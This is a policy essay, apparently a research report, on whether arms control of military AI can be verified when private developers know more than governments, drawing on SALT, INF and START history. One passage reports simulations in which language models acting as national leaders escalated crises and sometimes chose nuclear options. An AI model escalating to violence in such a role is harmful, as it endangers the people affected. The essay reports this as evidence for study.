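# What governments know about private AI developers, and what this means for arms control verification

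## The argument and the terms it uses

Arms control is diplomacy in which states agree to limit the weapons they develop, test, build, deploy or use. Its best-known agreements date from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union first capped and later cut their nuclear missiles while each stayed ready to destroy the other. Neither side took the other at its word, so the agreements relied on verification, the process of judging whether the other parties are complying. New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

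Armed forces are adopting artificial intelligence, and some researchers and officials want states to agree limits on AI-enabled military capabilities, meaning weapons, command systems or cyber tools whose performance depends on an AI model. Governments led the development of nuclear weapons and kept the results, but the most capable general-purpose AI models are trained by companies, known as frontier developers, that work mostly for commercial customers. These developers may know things about their models that their own governments do not.

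From that difference one can build an argument that verification would fail:

1. An arms agreement limits something that both sides can define and count.
2. Each government can declare fully what it has.
3. The rival can check the declaration.
4. For military AI, private companies hold much of the relevant knowledge.
5. Declarations about military AI would therefore be incomplete, and neither government could vouch for its own compliance.

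Much of this argument can be checked against history. The SALT talks of the 1970s, in which Soviet diplomats knew little about the missiles under discussion, bear on whether a government needs to declare its forces fully (step 2). The INF, START and New START treaties show how far a rival can check a detailed declaration (step 3). Arms control involved private industry long before AI, in chemical weapons, biological weapons and civil nuclear power. Those cases help show whether private ownership makes a useful declaration impossible or only means the government must first collect the information (steps 2 and 4). Step 4 also depends on how much Washington and Beijing now know about their own AI companies. Commercial models inside weapons are the hard case for defining and counting (step 1), and the proposals to monitor chips and data centres are meant to give a rival something it can check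 (step 3). The US–China talks of 2026 give some idea of what two governments in this position can promise each other (step 5).

The argument has a weakness, because a company can know a great deal that no treaty would require a government to declare. Private knowledge undermines a declaration only when the declaration depends on it. A defence minister who could not explain a missile's guidance system can still report how many missiles the country has. The same might be true of AI if the agreement limits something the government can see.

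### Three kinds of ignorance

People who say that nobody knows what military AI can do may have any of three parties in mind.

The rival knowledge gap is the difference between what a state knows about its own capabilities and what its adversary knows about them. Verification exists to narrow this gap, which can be wide even after an atomic bomb test. When the Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb, in August 1949, American aircraft collected radioactive traces from the atmosphere, but analysts still disagreed about whether a weapon had produced them, and President Truman seems to have remained doubtful about the Soviet bomb well after that. Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, describes this episode in a background paper in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026).

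A government may also not know what its own companies have built. The domestic knowledge gap is the difference between what a company knows about its AI systems and what its government knows. The same report summarises a roundtable of February 2026, at which more than 60 people from government, industry, universities and think tanks discussed AI and nuclear risk. Participants repeatedly observed that policymakers often do not understand current models in enough detail to write precise rules. They added that AI developers often do not understand nuclear operations or crisis decision-making well enough to foresee how their systems would behave there. A company could therefore share everything it knows about a model and still be unable to tell an officer how it would perform in a command post. These observations are testimony from people close to the problem, and they do not measure the size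 of the gap.

The developer may also not understand its own model. Machine learning adjusts a program automatically until it performs well, and Mittelsteadt (2021) writes in *AI Verification* that the result can be software that "not even the most talented engineers" can decipher. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, go further and hold that no method exists for verifying whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. Part of their evidence is a 2024 experiment in which Rivera and colleagues had five language models play national decision-makers in simulated crises. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. Those models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, are long out of date, but a 2025 experiment with twelve newer ones gave similar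 results. Simulations are a poor guide to what a model would do inside a real command system, but these do show behaviour that the developers had not specified and could not readily predict.

Different kinds of ignorance have different remedies. A law can compel a company to tell its government what the company knows, and an inspector can pass some of that knowledge to a rival government. Neither can uncover what nobody knows, and a state laboratory that trained the same model would understand it no better. Private ownership causes only the domestic gap.

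### How states check one another

United Nations bodies define verification as gathering and analysing information to judge whether a party is meeting its obligations. Computer scientists use the same word for testing whether software behaves as its designers intended, and Mittelsteadt warns against confusing the two. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and McKeon (2026) accuse AI writers of neglecting a further distinction within the nuclear field. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether anyone inside a state is diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. In arms control verification, each state tries to establish whether the other is keeping to the limits they agreed. The five-step argument is about verification between states, though a government that must answer for its companies will also need something like the IAEA's checks at home.

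Verification usually starts with a declaration, a party's formal statement of what it holds, where and in what numbers. A declaration proves nothing by itself, but it commits the party to specific claims that the other side can check. If a party has declared that a site holds no missiles, a satellite photograph of a missile there is evidence that the declaration is false.

To detect violations, states rely first on national technical means, which are their own remote monitoring systems, such as satellites and radar, used without entering the other's territory. These work well on things that are large, slow to build and hard to disguise. When they fall short, as they did with the mobile missiles that the INF Treaty banned, the parties may agree to on-site inspection, a visit by foreign or international inspectors to a facility. Hosts have good reasons to dislike such visits, so the usual compromise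 is managed access, which is inspection under rules that let the host shield secrets unrelated to compliance. States that cannot agree on limits may settle for a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step such as a hotline or notification that reduces misunderstanding without limiting arms.

None of these methods catches everything, so someone has to decide how much verification is enough. The standard test comes from Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defense. He considered verification effective if it would detect a move beyond the treaty's limits "in any militarily significant way" in time for the other side to respond and deny the cheater any benefit. Effective verification may therefore miss small violations, and may even miss a big one for a while, provided that the victim can still catch up afterwards. Mittelsteadt, who quotes the test, adds that even weaker verification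 has some value, since a government unsure whether it will get away with cheating may decide not to try.

Nitze's test complicates the argument about private developers because it concerns what the *other* side can detect. A rival with good enough satellites or sensors could be satisfied even if the declaring government were badly informed. However, the test leaves out accidental violation. A government that does not know what its companies are doing can break a treaty without meaning to, and cannot stop a breach it has not noticed. Daley (2026) raises a separate problem of timing in *Proving the Negative*. If a forbidden training run is caught only after someone has finished and copied the model, the other side learns of the violation too late for the discovery to serve as a warning.

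How much is enough is also a political question, as the test-ban talks of 1963 show. The United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so some tremors would have to be investigated on site. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgments rather than technical results. They reflected how much remaining doubt each government would accept and, for the Soviet Union, how much espionage it would risk. The governments also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language. The talks failed to produce a comprehensive ban, and the treaty the two sides signed later that year left out underground tests, the one category that required intrusive verification.

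In her history of the politics of verification, which Daley draws on here, Nancy Gallagher also explains why better science did not settle the dispute. A state can muffle an underground nuclear test by setting it off in a large enough cavity, which is called decoupling. The effect was real, but judging how practical it was required guesses about geology, construction and the other traces that the digging would leave. Opponents of a test ban took the guesses most favourable to the cheater and called the treaty unverifiable, while supporters stressed the difficulty of decoupling and the consequences of getting caught. Anyone who proposes limits on AI should expect opponents to argue the same way, because there will always be some conceivable way to cheat.

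### Why arms control is rare

Khrushchev's worry about spies is one case of a problem that Coe and Vaynman describe in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019). They argue that states seldom agree not to arm, even though both sides would save money, because inspections thorough enough to rule out cheating reveal too much. Fear of cheating alone is not enough of an explanation in their view, since a state could always prove its good faith by letting the other side look everywhere. But an inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. Because of this transparency–security trade-off, a deal needs enough transparency to assure one side, but not so much that it endangers the other.

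They work it out in a model with two states. One might arm in secret, and the other watches. In each period a secret effort costs the cheater *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. If it fails, the watcher still detects the attempt with probability *τ*. Let *S* be the total benefit that both sides lose if the deal collapses, *G* what the cheater gains by having the new weapon compared with getting caught and punished, and *δ* (less than 1) the weight that the states give to the next period relative to this one. The potential cheater will keep to the deal only if

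*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλG* − *k*.

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat, which is the expected gain from cheating minus its cost. The left-hand side is the benefit at stake multiplied by the chance that the cheating is discovered, either because the weapon appears or because the watcher detects the attempt first. If *λ* is 0.1 and *τ* is 0.3, the probability of discovery in a given period is 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.37. If *τ* is 0.8, it is 0.82. The inequality sets a minimum for *τ*, which rises when a state can arm faster or when the weapon would matter more.

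If satellites and spies already reach that minimum, the states can make a deal without inspections. If they do not, the potential cheater has to be more open. This raises *τ*, but it may also expose weak points that help the watcher attack or out-arm its rival. Past a certain level of openness, the watcher would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by honouring the deal, so there is a maximum as well as a minimum. When the minimum is above the maximum, no deal is possible, even if both sides want one. In the model, if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat.

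The historical evidence fits the model quite well. Between the world wars the great powers limited their battleships without inspections. American officials thought battleships "easy to count and difficult to hide". The powers failed to limit air forces because civilian aircraft factories could switch to making bombers, and only inspectors could have monitored the factories. Britain refused inspectors partly because it was embarrassed that its stocks of war material had run dangerously low and did not want France to find out. A CIA report of 1951 described the dilemma in almost the same terms as the model, noting that more thorough inspection would make Soviet concealment harder and American disclosures more damaging. In Iraq in the 1990s, the office responsible for hiding Saddam Hussein's weapons programmes also protected him, so inspectors could not examine one function without exposing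 the other. Iraq obstructed them even though it had suspended the programmes by 1996, and Washington took the obstruction as a sign of guilt.

Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their cases make up almost 40 per cent of all arming in the past two centuries. That figure does not measure the share of failed agreements that the trade-off explains, which would be much harder to establish. Domestic politics or plain hostility surely caused some of the failures. Still, the documents show officials in several countries and periods weighing this trade-off.

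The theory has opposing implications for AI. It predicts that cyber weapons will be harder to limit than warships because nobody can easily see them or tell them from civilian software, and AI models share both traits. But it also holds that inspection is safer at sites owned by civilian firms with no security role, since these sites hold few military secrets, so private ownership should make AI easier to inspect than a missile factory. How far this holds depends on what else the site is used for. Daley observes that one cluster of chips may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes, and that the company also has industrial secrets to protect. He also expects a cycle in which fear of spying limits access, limited access leaves doubt, and doubt gives domestic opponents a reason to demand more access.

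A simplifying assumption of the model is that each state is a single actor that always knows whether it has armed. This leaves out the domestic knowledge gap, so the theory can explain why a rival might not be allowed to inspect, but not what happens when the government itself has not inspected.

### Who makes the claim about private developers

Henry Kissinger, who helped negotiate the first SALT agreements as a senior American official, and the political scientist Graham Allison made the point about private companies early. *The Path to AI Arms Control* (Kissinger and Allison, 2023) listed three differences between AI and nuclear weapons. Private companies were driving AI, and their scientists were far ahead of any comparable effort in government. Nuclear weapons were physical objects that a rival could count, while AI was digital and its deployment hard to observe. And AI was moving too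 fast for negotiations that take decades. Kissinger and Allison concluded that private companies would give too little weight to national interests when they balanced risks against rewards. This concern was about the companies' motives, and they did not claim that governments would be unable to report what their companies had. They proposed that the American and Chinese presidents explain to each other how each was keeping domestic companies from exporting risks, which assumes that a president can find out.

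Fujimoto and Benz, of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, discussed the same three differences in 2026 and added a parallel with the Biological Weapons Convention, which still has no formal verification system after decades of negotiation. They attribute this to the mix of governments and private industry in the field, the worldwide spread of research skills, and the fact that most of the technology also has peaceful uses. They think military AI will probably be even harder to verify. In their account, private industry is one of several obstacles, and the unpredictability of the models is at least as important.

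Others are pessimistic about verification without mentioning companies. Lin (2025), writing about AI in nuclear command and control, expects no international limits there because verification would remain daunting "even with highly intrusive inspections". Mittelsteadt names complexity, invisibility and secrecy as the obstacles to inspecting military AI, and all three would also hinder inspection of a purely governmental programme. He suggests avoiding some of the difficulty by inspecting only the subsystem that matters, such as the one that fires the weapon, and leaving the rest closed.

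The literature firmly supports the claim that private companies lead AI, and moderately supports the claim that officials understand the models less well than the companies do. Far fewer sources go on to infer that a government cannot vouch for itself, and that inference needs its own evidence.

### Does the nuclear comparison mislead?

All of this compares AI to nuclear weapons, which some specialists think is a mistake. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* objects that AI, unlike nuclear technology, is a general-purpose technology. Panda and the international relations scholar Christopher David LaRoche developed a fuller critique in a 2026 essay in *Foreign Affairs*. They see "no comparable analog to the public release" of a powerful capability that anybody can use and improve in the nuclear world (quoted in Gibbons, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*,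 2026). In a podcast discussion, *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (2026), they also argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, and should come first.

Panda's background paper for the Federation of American Scientists makes the technical case. The IAEA can use physics to set in advance roughly how much uranium or plutonium counts as a significant quantity. Nobody can set a similar threshold for training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, because data, training methods and design also affect how dangerous the model is. States have always monopolised the nuclear material in weapons programmes, whereas private firms make and distribute computing power around the world. Panda also thinks AI may spread gradually, as electricity and aviation did, without ever having an event like Hiroshima to mark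 its arrival.

Fujimoto and Benz defend the comparison by arguing that the stakes are similar, that nuclear arms control offers the longest record of hostile superpowers building agreements they could verify, and that AI researchers already know its basic ideas. The record is a better reason than researchers' familiarity, which is only a convenience, but it is less reassuring than it was. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) judges that rebuilding the superpower-era approach is unlikely to work even for nuclear weapons, now that there are three nuclear "peers" with unresolved political disputes. If so, some of the difficulty that seems specific to AI comes from current political conditions, which also affect nuclear arms control.

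The critics still accept parts of the nuclear experience. Panda and McKeon identify verification as one area where it offers useful guidance, and they conclude from it that the main obstacles to verification were political, even when the technology was also inadequate. Daley also borrows arms control's methods for reasoning about what one can observe and what an inspection gives away. He does not adopt its strategy, because some nuclear agreements depended on both sides accepting parity and mutual vulnerability, and a country that expects to win an AI race outright has no such reason for restraint.

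## SALT: counting Soviet missiles that Soviet diplomats knew little about

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) suggest that negotiators can agree to limit their own country's forces without knowing them in detail. The United States and the Soviet Union opened the talks in 1969, reached an interim agreement on offensive missiles in 1972 and signed a fuller treaty, SALT II, in 1979. According to their own ambassador, the Soviet diplomats at the table knew very little about Soviet missiles. The Americans knew a good deal about those missiles because, after guessing badly in the 1950s, they had built satellites to observe them.

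### Two gaps that did not exist

In 1955 the Soviet air force showed off a new heavy bomber, the Bison, at an air display in Moscow. The same ten aircraft seem to have flown past the reviewing stand repeatedly in different formations, so foreign observers thought they had seen at least 20. Analysts who allowed for aircraft under repair inferred a fleet of up to 40. The ten they saw were probably the only Bisons in existence, according to *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, a CIA history of the episode. American estimates of Soviet bomber production stayed much too high until the end of 1957, and Washington worried about a "bomber gap".

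In July 1956 American U-2 spy planes photographed nine Soviet long-range bomber bases. The photographs showed no Bison bombers at any of them, which dispelled the belief in a bomber gap. The White House could now refuse Air Force requests for more B-52 bombers, but it could not explain why without revealing its source. *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, a White House memo by the president's son, shows how far the official estimates fell. In 1957 the intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have 250 to 450 heavy bombers and tankers in 1959. In 1958 they lowered that forecast to 100 to 150.

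The agencies repeated the mistake with intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which can reach one superpower from the other's territory. An internal CIA history (1975) records that two of the new estimates they prepared in late 1959 were the first to give more weight to the number of launchers than to the number of missiles, because launchers mattered more militarily. These two estimates also led to an open dispute with the Air Force about how large a force the Soviet Union meant to build. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) sets out the rival forecasts of 1960. *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), from the Office of the Historian, gives the numbers that replaced them in the joint estimate of September 1961.

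| Estimate | Soviet ICBM launchers, 1961 | Soviet ICBM launchers, mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | about 50 | about 250 |

The Air Force, which would operate any missiles Washington bought in response, gave the highest estimate every time, and there was too little evidence to prove it wrong.

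The CORONA satellites began returning film in August 1960. Gresham, a military historian, thinks the U-2 improved the estimates somewhat, but that the estimates became a credible basis for policy only with CORONA and other new sources. By September 1961 analysts had positively identified Soviet ICBM sites for the first time. They had also noticed that launch pads at the Soviet test range closely resembled those in the field, so they knew what to look for elsewhere. They thought they had good coverage of more than half the territory where ICBMs were most likely to be.

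The new evidence confirmed the earlier estimate of 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them aimed at Europe, but corrected the belief that these missiles were in mobile units. By October 1963, according to a later estimate published by the Office of the Historian, the United States had located 18 ICBM complexes with about 220 launchers finished or under construction, of which 105 to 120 were operational. The joint forecast from two years earlier had been about right, and the Air Force's had been more than double the real number.

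All this happened without help from the Soviet government, whose propaganda had encouraged the exaggeration. When the talks began six years later, the Americans already had their own count of Soviet missiles.

### Why the 1972 agreement limited launchers

The Interim Agreement of May 1972 was to last five years. It barred both sides from starting to build new fixed ICBM launchers and capped the launchers on submarines, but it did not specify how many ICBM launchers either side had. Each government would rely on its own national technical means, chiefly satellites, to see whether the other was digging new silos.

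Two prohibitions protected this arrangement, and SALT II later repeated them. The first barred each side from interfering with the other's national technical means, so attacking a photographic satellite would break the agreement. The second barred deliberate concealment that impeded verification. From 1972, camouflage netting over a silo was itself a possible violation, and the Americans could demand an explanation without first proving what the netting hid. The rule exempted existing construction practices, so a shipyard that had always built submarines under a roof could continue to do so.

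Complaints went to the Standing Consultative Commission, a private forum with one commissioner from each country. Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner, described its work in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). Each American complaint began when US intelligence noticed something possibly questionable. Analysts studied it before the commissioner asked the Soviet side to explain it. The two sides exchanged some formal notices, including reports of launchers they had dismantled, but the Americans relied on their own observations rather than checking a Soviet inventory.

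Missile silos suited this method. The analysts of September 1961 had already noted that a rapid Soviet build-up would need a major programme of site construction, which they expected to detect. Detecting it would provide the early warning that Nitze's test requires. An increase in warheads would give no such warning, because by 1972 one missile could carry several, each aimed at a different target (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRV), and a satellite photograph of a closed silo does not show how many warheads the missile inside has.

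Visibility was one reason SALT left out MIRVs. Another was that the United States was ahead in them and did not mind leaving them out. Richard Perle, a leading critic of SALT, argued in *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Richard Perle* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1987) that the agreement froze submarine numbers, where the Soviet Union led, but let the Soviet Union catch up in MIRVs. An interviewer for The New York Review of Books recalled that supporters had sold the agreement to the American public on the opposite expectation, that better American technology would offset the Soviet lead in launchers.

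Perle was right to worry. General Edward Rowny, who represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff at SALT II, complained in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs* that "launchers don't kill", and that the Soviet Union was evading the agreement's purpose by putting more warheads, and more accurate ones, on its permitted launchers. The two governments had limited launchers, which they could count, and the competition moved to the number and accuracy of the warheads.

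### Counting what nobody could see

SALT II dealt with warheads by making assumptions about them. Once either side had tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every missile of that type counted as having them. The same applied to launchers. The American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, which contains the treaty and its agreed interpretations, shows that all the ICBM launchers around two Soviet towns, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, counted as MIRV launchers, whatever each one held. The Soviet Union also promised to alter its 31 Myasishchev tankers (the type of aircraft that Americans called the Bison) within six months, so that anyone could see from the outside that they could not do a heavy bomber's job.

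When no such rule would work, the negotiators sometimes banned the weapon. The Soviet SS-16 was an ICBM that shared parts with the SS-20, a shorter-range missile outside the treaty. The Americans doubted they could tell the two apart once both were deployed, so the Soviet Union agreed not to build the SS-16.

Under these rules, a missile with one warhead counted against its owner's MIRV allowance if its type had been tested with ten. Both sides accepted this overcounting because the alternative was to let the other's inspectors open the missile, which neither would have allowed in 1979. The rules are a useful precedent for anything whose dangerous properties are hidden inside an ordinary-looking case, provided that the case is visible.

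### The numbers of 1979

SALT II also introduced an exchange of data. On 18 June 1979, the day the treaty was signed, each side gave the other a written statement of its forces. The Federation of American Scientists (1979) has published both. The Soviet Union declared 1,398 ICBM launchers, 608 of them for missiles with MIRVs, along with 950 launchers on submarines and 156 heavy bombers. The United States declared 1,054 ICBM launchers, 656 launchers on submarines and 573 heavy bombers.

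The Soviet total was 2,504, which was above the treaty's first ceiling of 2,400 and 254 above the ceiling of 2,250 that was to apply by the end of 1981. By declaring these numbers, the Soviet Union committed itself to scrapping a specific number of weapons. The American total was 2,283, so the United States would have had to remove only 33.

According to the Federation of American Scientists' account of the negotiations, the United States neither required the Soviet data to verify the treaty nor relied on it. The lists, which the commission was to update at every session, showed that both governments were applying the definitions in the same way. A difference between the Soviet number and the American count would have exposed either a misunderstanding about what counted as a launcher or an attempt to cheat.

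The Senate never approved the treaty. President Carter asked it to delay consideration after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and each government said it would observe the limits as long as the other did. Carter's successor, Ronald Reagan, accused the Soviet Union of violations in 1984 and 1985, and in May 1986 he announced that the United States would no longer base decisions about its strategic forces on the treaty.

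### The quarrel over test signals

One of Reagan's accusations concerned telemetry, the measurements that a missile radios to its engineers during a test flight. American listening posts recorded these signals, which helped reveal things that satellite photographs could not show, including a missile's weight. Weight mattered because SALT II allowed each side only one new type of light ICBM. A missile counted as new if, among other things, its launch-weight or throw-weight (the weight of the warheads and the devices that release them) differed by more than five per cent from that of missiles already tested.

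The Soviet Union encrypted some of its telemetry, and the Americans objected. The compromise prohibited both sides from deliberately denying telemetry, by encryption or any other means, when this would impede verification of the treaty. They could still encrypt other telemetry.

Rowny, who had wanted a complete ban on encryption, called this a "Catch 22". He said the Soviet side promised not to encrypt anything relevant to the treaty's provisions, then refused to include the provisions that would have made the data relevant. He overstated the case, since the limits on launch-weight and throw-weight did make some telemetry relevant. But he was right to dislike a compromise that left each side unable to tell whether the data the other encrypted was relevant.

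Telemetry, the signals a missile sends during a test flight, was as close as SALT came to checking how weapons performed rather than how many there were. The United States could count silos by satellite without Soviet cooperation, but to learn what a missile could do, it needed the Soviet Union to leave those signals readable.

### What Ambassador Dobrynin did not know

In May 1994, veterans of the negotiations from both countries met at Musgrove Plantation in Georgia to compare memories. Savranskaya and Welch (1994) prepared the transcript, *SALT II and the Growth of Mistrust*. The speakers included Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington from 1962 to 1986, who had dealt with every American administration involved in SALT.

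Dobrynin told the meeting that no Soviet diplomat, including himself and the other top ambassadors, knew Soviet military doctrine beyond the official line that the country was always on the defensive. He did not know how powerful the missiles were or whether either side could disarm the other with a first strike. The Foreign Ministry got what it knew about nuclear war from American sources. He said that in the talks the Americans always offered the figures for Soviet weapons, and the Soviet side confirmed or corrected them.

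Dobrynin said more the next morning, in a session whose transcript the National Security Archive holds. He said Moscow sometimes asked him to find things out from the Americans, though many of the questions he put to them were his own. In his telegrams home he used Western names for Soviet weapons, because the Russian ones were secret. One of these weapons was the Backfire, a bomber that the two governments argued about for years. He only ever saw it in a photograph in an American magazine. He once asked the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, to let the negotiators visit a factory or an airfield so that they would know what they were discussing, but this was impossible.

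Dobrynin was a good storyteller recalling events 15 years after the treaty, to an audience that kept laughing, and he admitted to exaggerating. His claim that the Soviet side never offered a figure cannot be literally true, since the Soviet statement of June 1979 contains many. He also knew more than most of his colleagues. He had trained as an aviation engineer, and friends in the General Staff, the Soviet military's central planning body, told him things in confidence.

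Garthoff (1998), who was executive secretary of the American delegation at SALT I, supports the general picture in *Foreign Affairs Oral History Project*. He recalled that the American chief negotiator wanted exploratory private talks with his Soviet counterpart, Deputy Foreign Minister Vladimir Semenov, but Semenov avoided them and sent two subordinates to talk to Garthoff instead. Garthoff thought this kept Semenov away from subjects he knew little about and let him disown anything the subordinates said.

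The United States could count silos despite the secrecy, which mostly harmed Soviet diplomacy. Dobrynin thought it had made that diplomacy crude. Diplomats who could not discuss what the weapons were for could only compare totals and demand equality. His instructions listed what to refuse but not what Moscow really wanted, so he had little to trade.

### Could a company play the General Staff's part?

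So far, the Soviet case is evidence against the second step of the argument about private developers. The Soviet Union had a large domestic knowledge gap between its soldiers and its diplomats, but it still signed two agreements and produced a declaration. The chief of the Soviet delegation, a diplomat, could sign a declaration of 1,398 launchers even if he had never seen a launcher, because others in his government knew the right number and his superiors could order them to supply it.

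Those superiors sat on the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee. *The Big Five* (Savel'yev and Detinov 1995), written by two participants in the process, describes how a Politburo commission of that name supervised the negotiations from 1969. Paul Warnke, who led the American delegation in 1977 and 1978, told the broadcaster WGBH he had heard that the Soviet ministries had no joint working groups at lower levels, so they had to take their disagreements to the Politburo. This arrangement slowed the negotiations, but it meant that one body had authority over both the negotiators and the people who knew about the missiles.

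A private company is outside that chain of command, so a government needs a law or a contract to get the same information. The difference is real but smaller than it looks. Private firms built America's missiles, and Washington could still declare 1,054 ICBM launchers in SALT because the Air Force had ordered the missiles, paid for them and put them in its own silos.

In December 1989 the American government was able to open a private weapons laboratory to its main adversary because the work there was being done under a government contract. Eight leading Soviet scientists visited a TRW laboratory in San Juan Capistrano, California, where the company was developing a laser intended to destroy Soviet missiles from space. Nazarkin, who went with them as head of the Soviet negotiating team, describes the visit in *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* (2021). Secretary of State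 James Baker had issued the invitation without asking for a return visit, and Nazarkin is sure that Moscow would otherwise have refused it. The visit was a demonstration rather than an inspection, since the hosts chose what to show and there was no agreed limit to check. It did not change the Soviet position.

Unlike the laser, a frontier AI model is usually built on its developer's own initiative. The developer usually also pays for it with private money and keeps it on computers that it controls. If the armed forces later buy access, they know what they have bought, but not necessarily what else the company has. The government could then declare its own purchases, much as the Air Force declared its silos, but it would need the power to ask the company about the rest before it could declare that too.

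State ownership does not guarantee control either. *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, which draws on interviews with former Soviet officials, describes a military–industrial complex powerful enough to drive decisions "without real consideration of the political consequences". Its example is the SS-20, whose resemblance to the SS-16 had caused so much trouble. The Politburo could find out how many missiles its arms industry had built more easily than it could decide whether the industry should build them.

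The missing chain of command between a government and its AI companies therefore matters most when the rival cannot make its own count. If Soviet officers had lied to the Politburo about the number of silos, American satellites would have exposed the false total. But if a company misleads its government about a model that no foreign sensor can detect, the government will repeat the false statement in good faith and nobody will correct it.

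### Did knowledge come first?

One objection to using the Cold War as a standard in this way is that the detailed lists for which arms control is famous came late. The Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies' *Nuclear Arms Reduction*, from a Russian research centre, dates the first exchange of full and detailed data to the INF Treaty of 1987, 18 years after SALT began. If arms control produced much of the knowledge, it makes little sense to reject an AI agreement because governments do not yet have it.

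SALT supports much of this. The 1979 treaty gave ICBM totals, which the 1972 agreement had not. Over seven years of meetings in between, the two sides settled what counted as a launcher, how to dismantle one and how to report it. The treaty's rules on visible differences even changed what the weapons looked like, to make the next count easier.

The two sides also did not need to understand each other's plans. The 1972 Interim Agreement required the Americans only to count Soviet launchers, which they did well. They were much worse at reading Soviet intentions. *The National Security Archive's Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009) recounts a 1972 Soviet command exercise in which Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, was briefed on what an American attack would do and then had to press a button to launch a simulated response.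 According to a general who was there, Brezhnev trembled and asked his defence minister whether it was definitely an exercise. Meanwhile, officials in Washington went on planning for a Soviet leadership that might be persuaded to strike first.

But the objection goes too far if it means that the parties can start out knowing nothing about each other's weapons. The United States had found 18 Soviet missile complexes by 1963, before there was any treaty, and arms control later added detail to this rough picture. Without that count, the freeze of 1972 would have rested on the Soviets' word alone, and Americans who had feared a bomber gap would hardly have accepted it.

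Soviet diplomats also learned about their own country's forces from the talks. Dobrynin said he got much of what he knew from the American negotiators, and gradually came to feel that they knew more about Soviet weapons than he did. The text of SALT II lists each Soviet missile with MIRVs under both its American and Soviet names, so a Soviet diplomat who knew a missile only as the SS-18 could learn from the treaty that his own government designated it the RS-20.

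## INF, START and New START: declarations checked by inspectors

The lists that the superpowers exchanged under SALT II gave national totals, and neither side could send inspectors to missile bases to check them. Under three later treaties, each government listed its weapons site by site, and the other sent inspectors to check the list on site. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which took effect in June 1988, banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. START, signed in 1991, reduced long-range missiles, bombers and their warheads, and New START replaced it in 2011. These treaties are the best available test of whether a rival can check a detailed declaration (step 3 of the argument).

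### From declaration to dispute

Each side declared how many weapons of each type it had, where they were, and their dimensions. An inspector with a tape measure could confirm that a missile was the type on the list, and serial numbers made it harder to swap one missile for another. Mauricio Baker (2023) writes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that the governments obtained this information by requiring the operators of their facilities to keep records and report them. He points out that a rival cannot disprove a false national total without knowing about most of the bases, whereas a visit to one base can disprove the figure declared for it.

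The parties also had to agree when a weapon started to count. Under START, a long-range missile counted once it first left the factory, so engineers' work inside the factory did not affect the totals. A submarine's launchers counted once the submarine was in the water. A silo counted once builders had poured the concrete, or 12 months after they started digging, whichever came first. These rules are in the treaty's text, published by the human rights group Equipo Nizkor as *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*.

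Soviet diplomats may still have had trouble getting numbers out of their own military. At a meeting in Washington in March 1988, Ambassador Obukhov proposed counting every American B-52 bomber as carrying 28 cruise missiles and every B-1 as carrying 22. Paul Nitze, now negotiating for the United States, asked for the matching figures for Soviet bombers. Obukhov did not have them and invited American suggestions, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Conversation*. He may only have been bargaining, but his lack of figures fits what Dobrynin described. In the final treaty, most American bombers with long-range cruise missiles counted as ten warheads and most Soviet ones as eight.

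A list goes out of date when a missile moves, so each side had to notify the other of changes. Mobile missiles were the hardest to track. At the same meeting Nitze outlined a scheme that would confine them to restricted areas and let only a few out at a time, after notification. He made an exception for a crisis, when a country might need to scatter its missiles to save them from attack. START kept the exception and, as Baker notes, let either party suspend nearly all of the treaty's verification for such a dispersal. Both governments accepted this large gap because an adversary could use an always accurate list to target the missiles.

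INF inspections began with a baseline count. The United States and the Soviet Union carried out more than 150 inspections over eight weeks in July and August 1988. In the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Head Home After Viewing Missile Facilities*, an officer from the Pentagon's new On-Site Inspection Agency described the job as "basically to count and record". After that, each side could make up to 20 short-notice visits a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for the last five.

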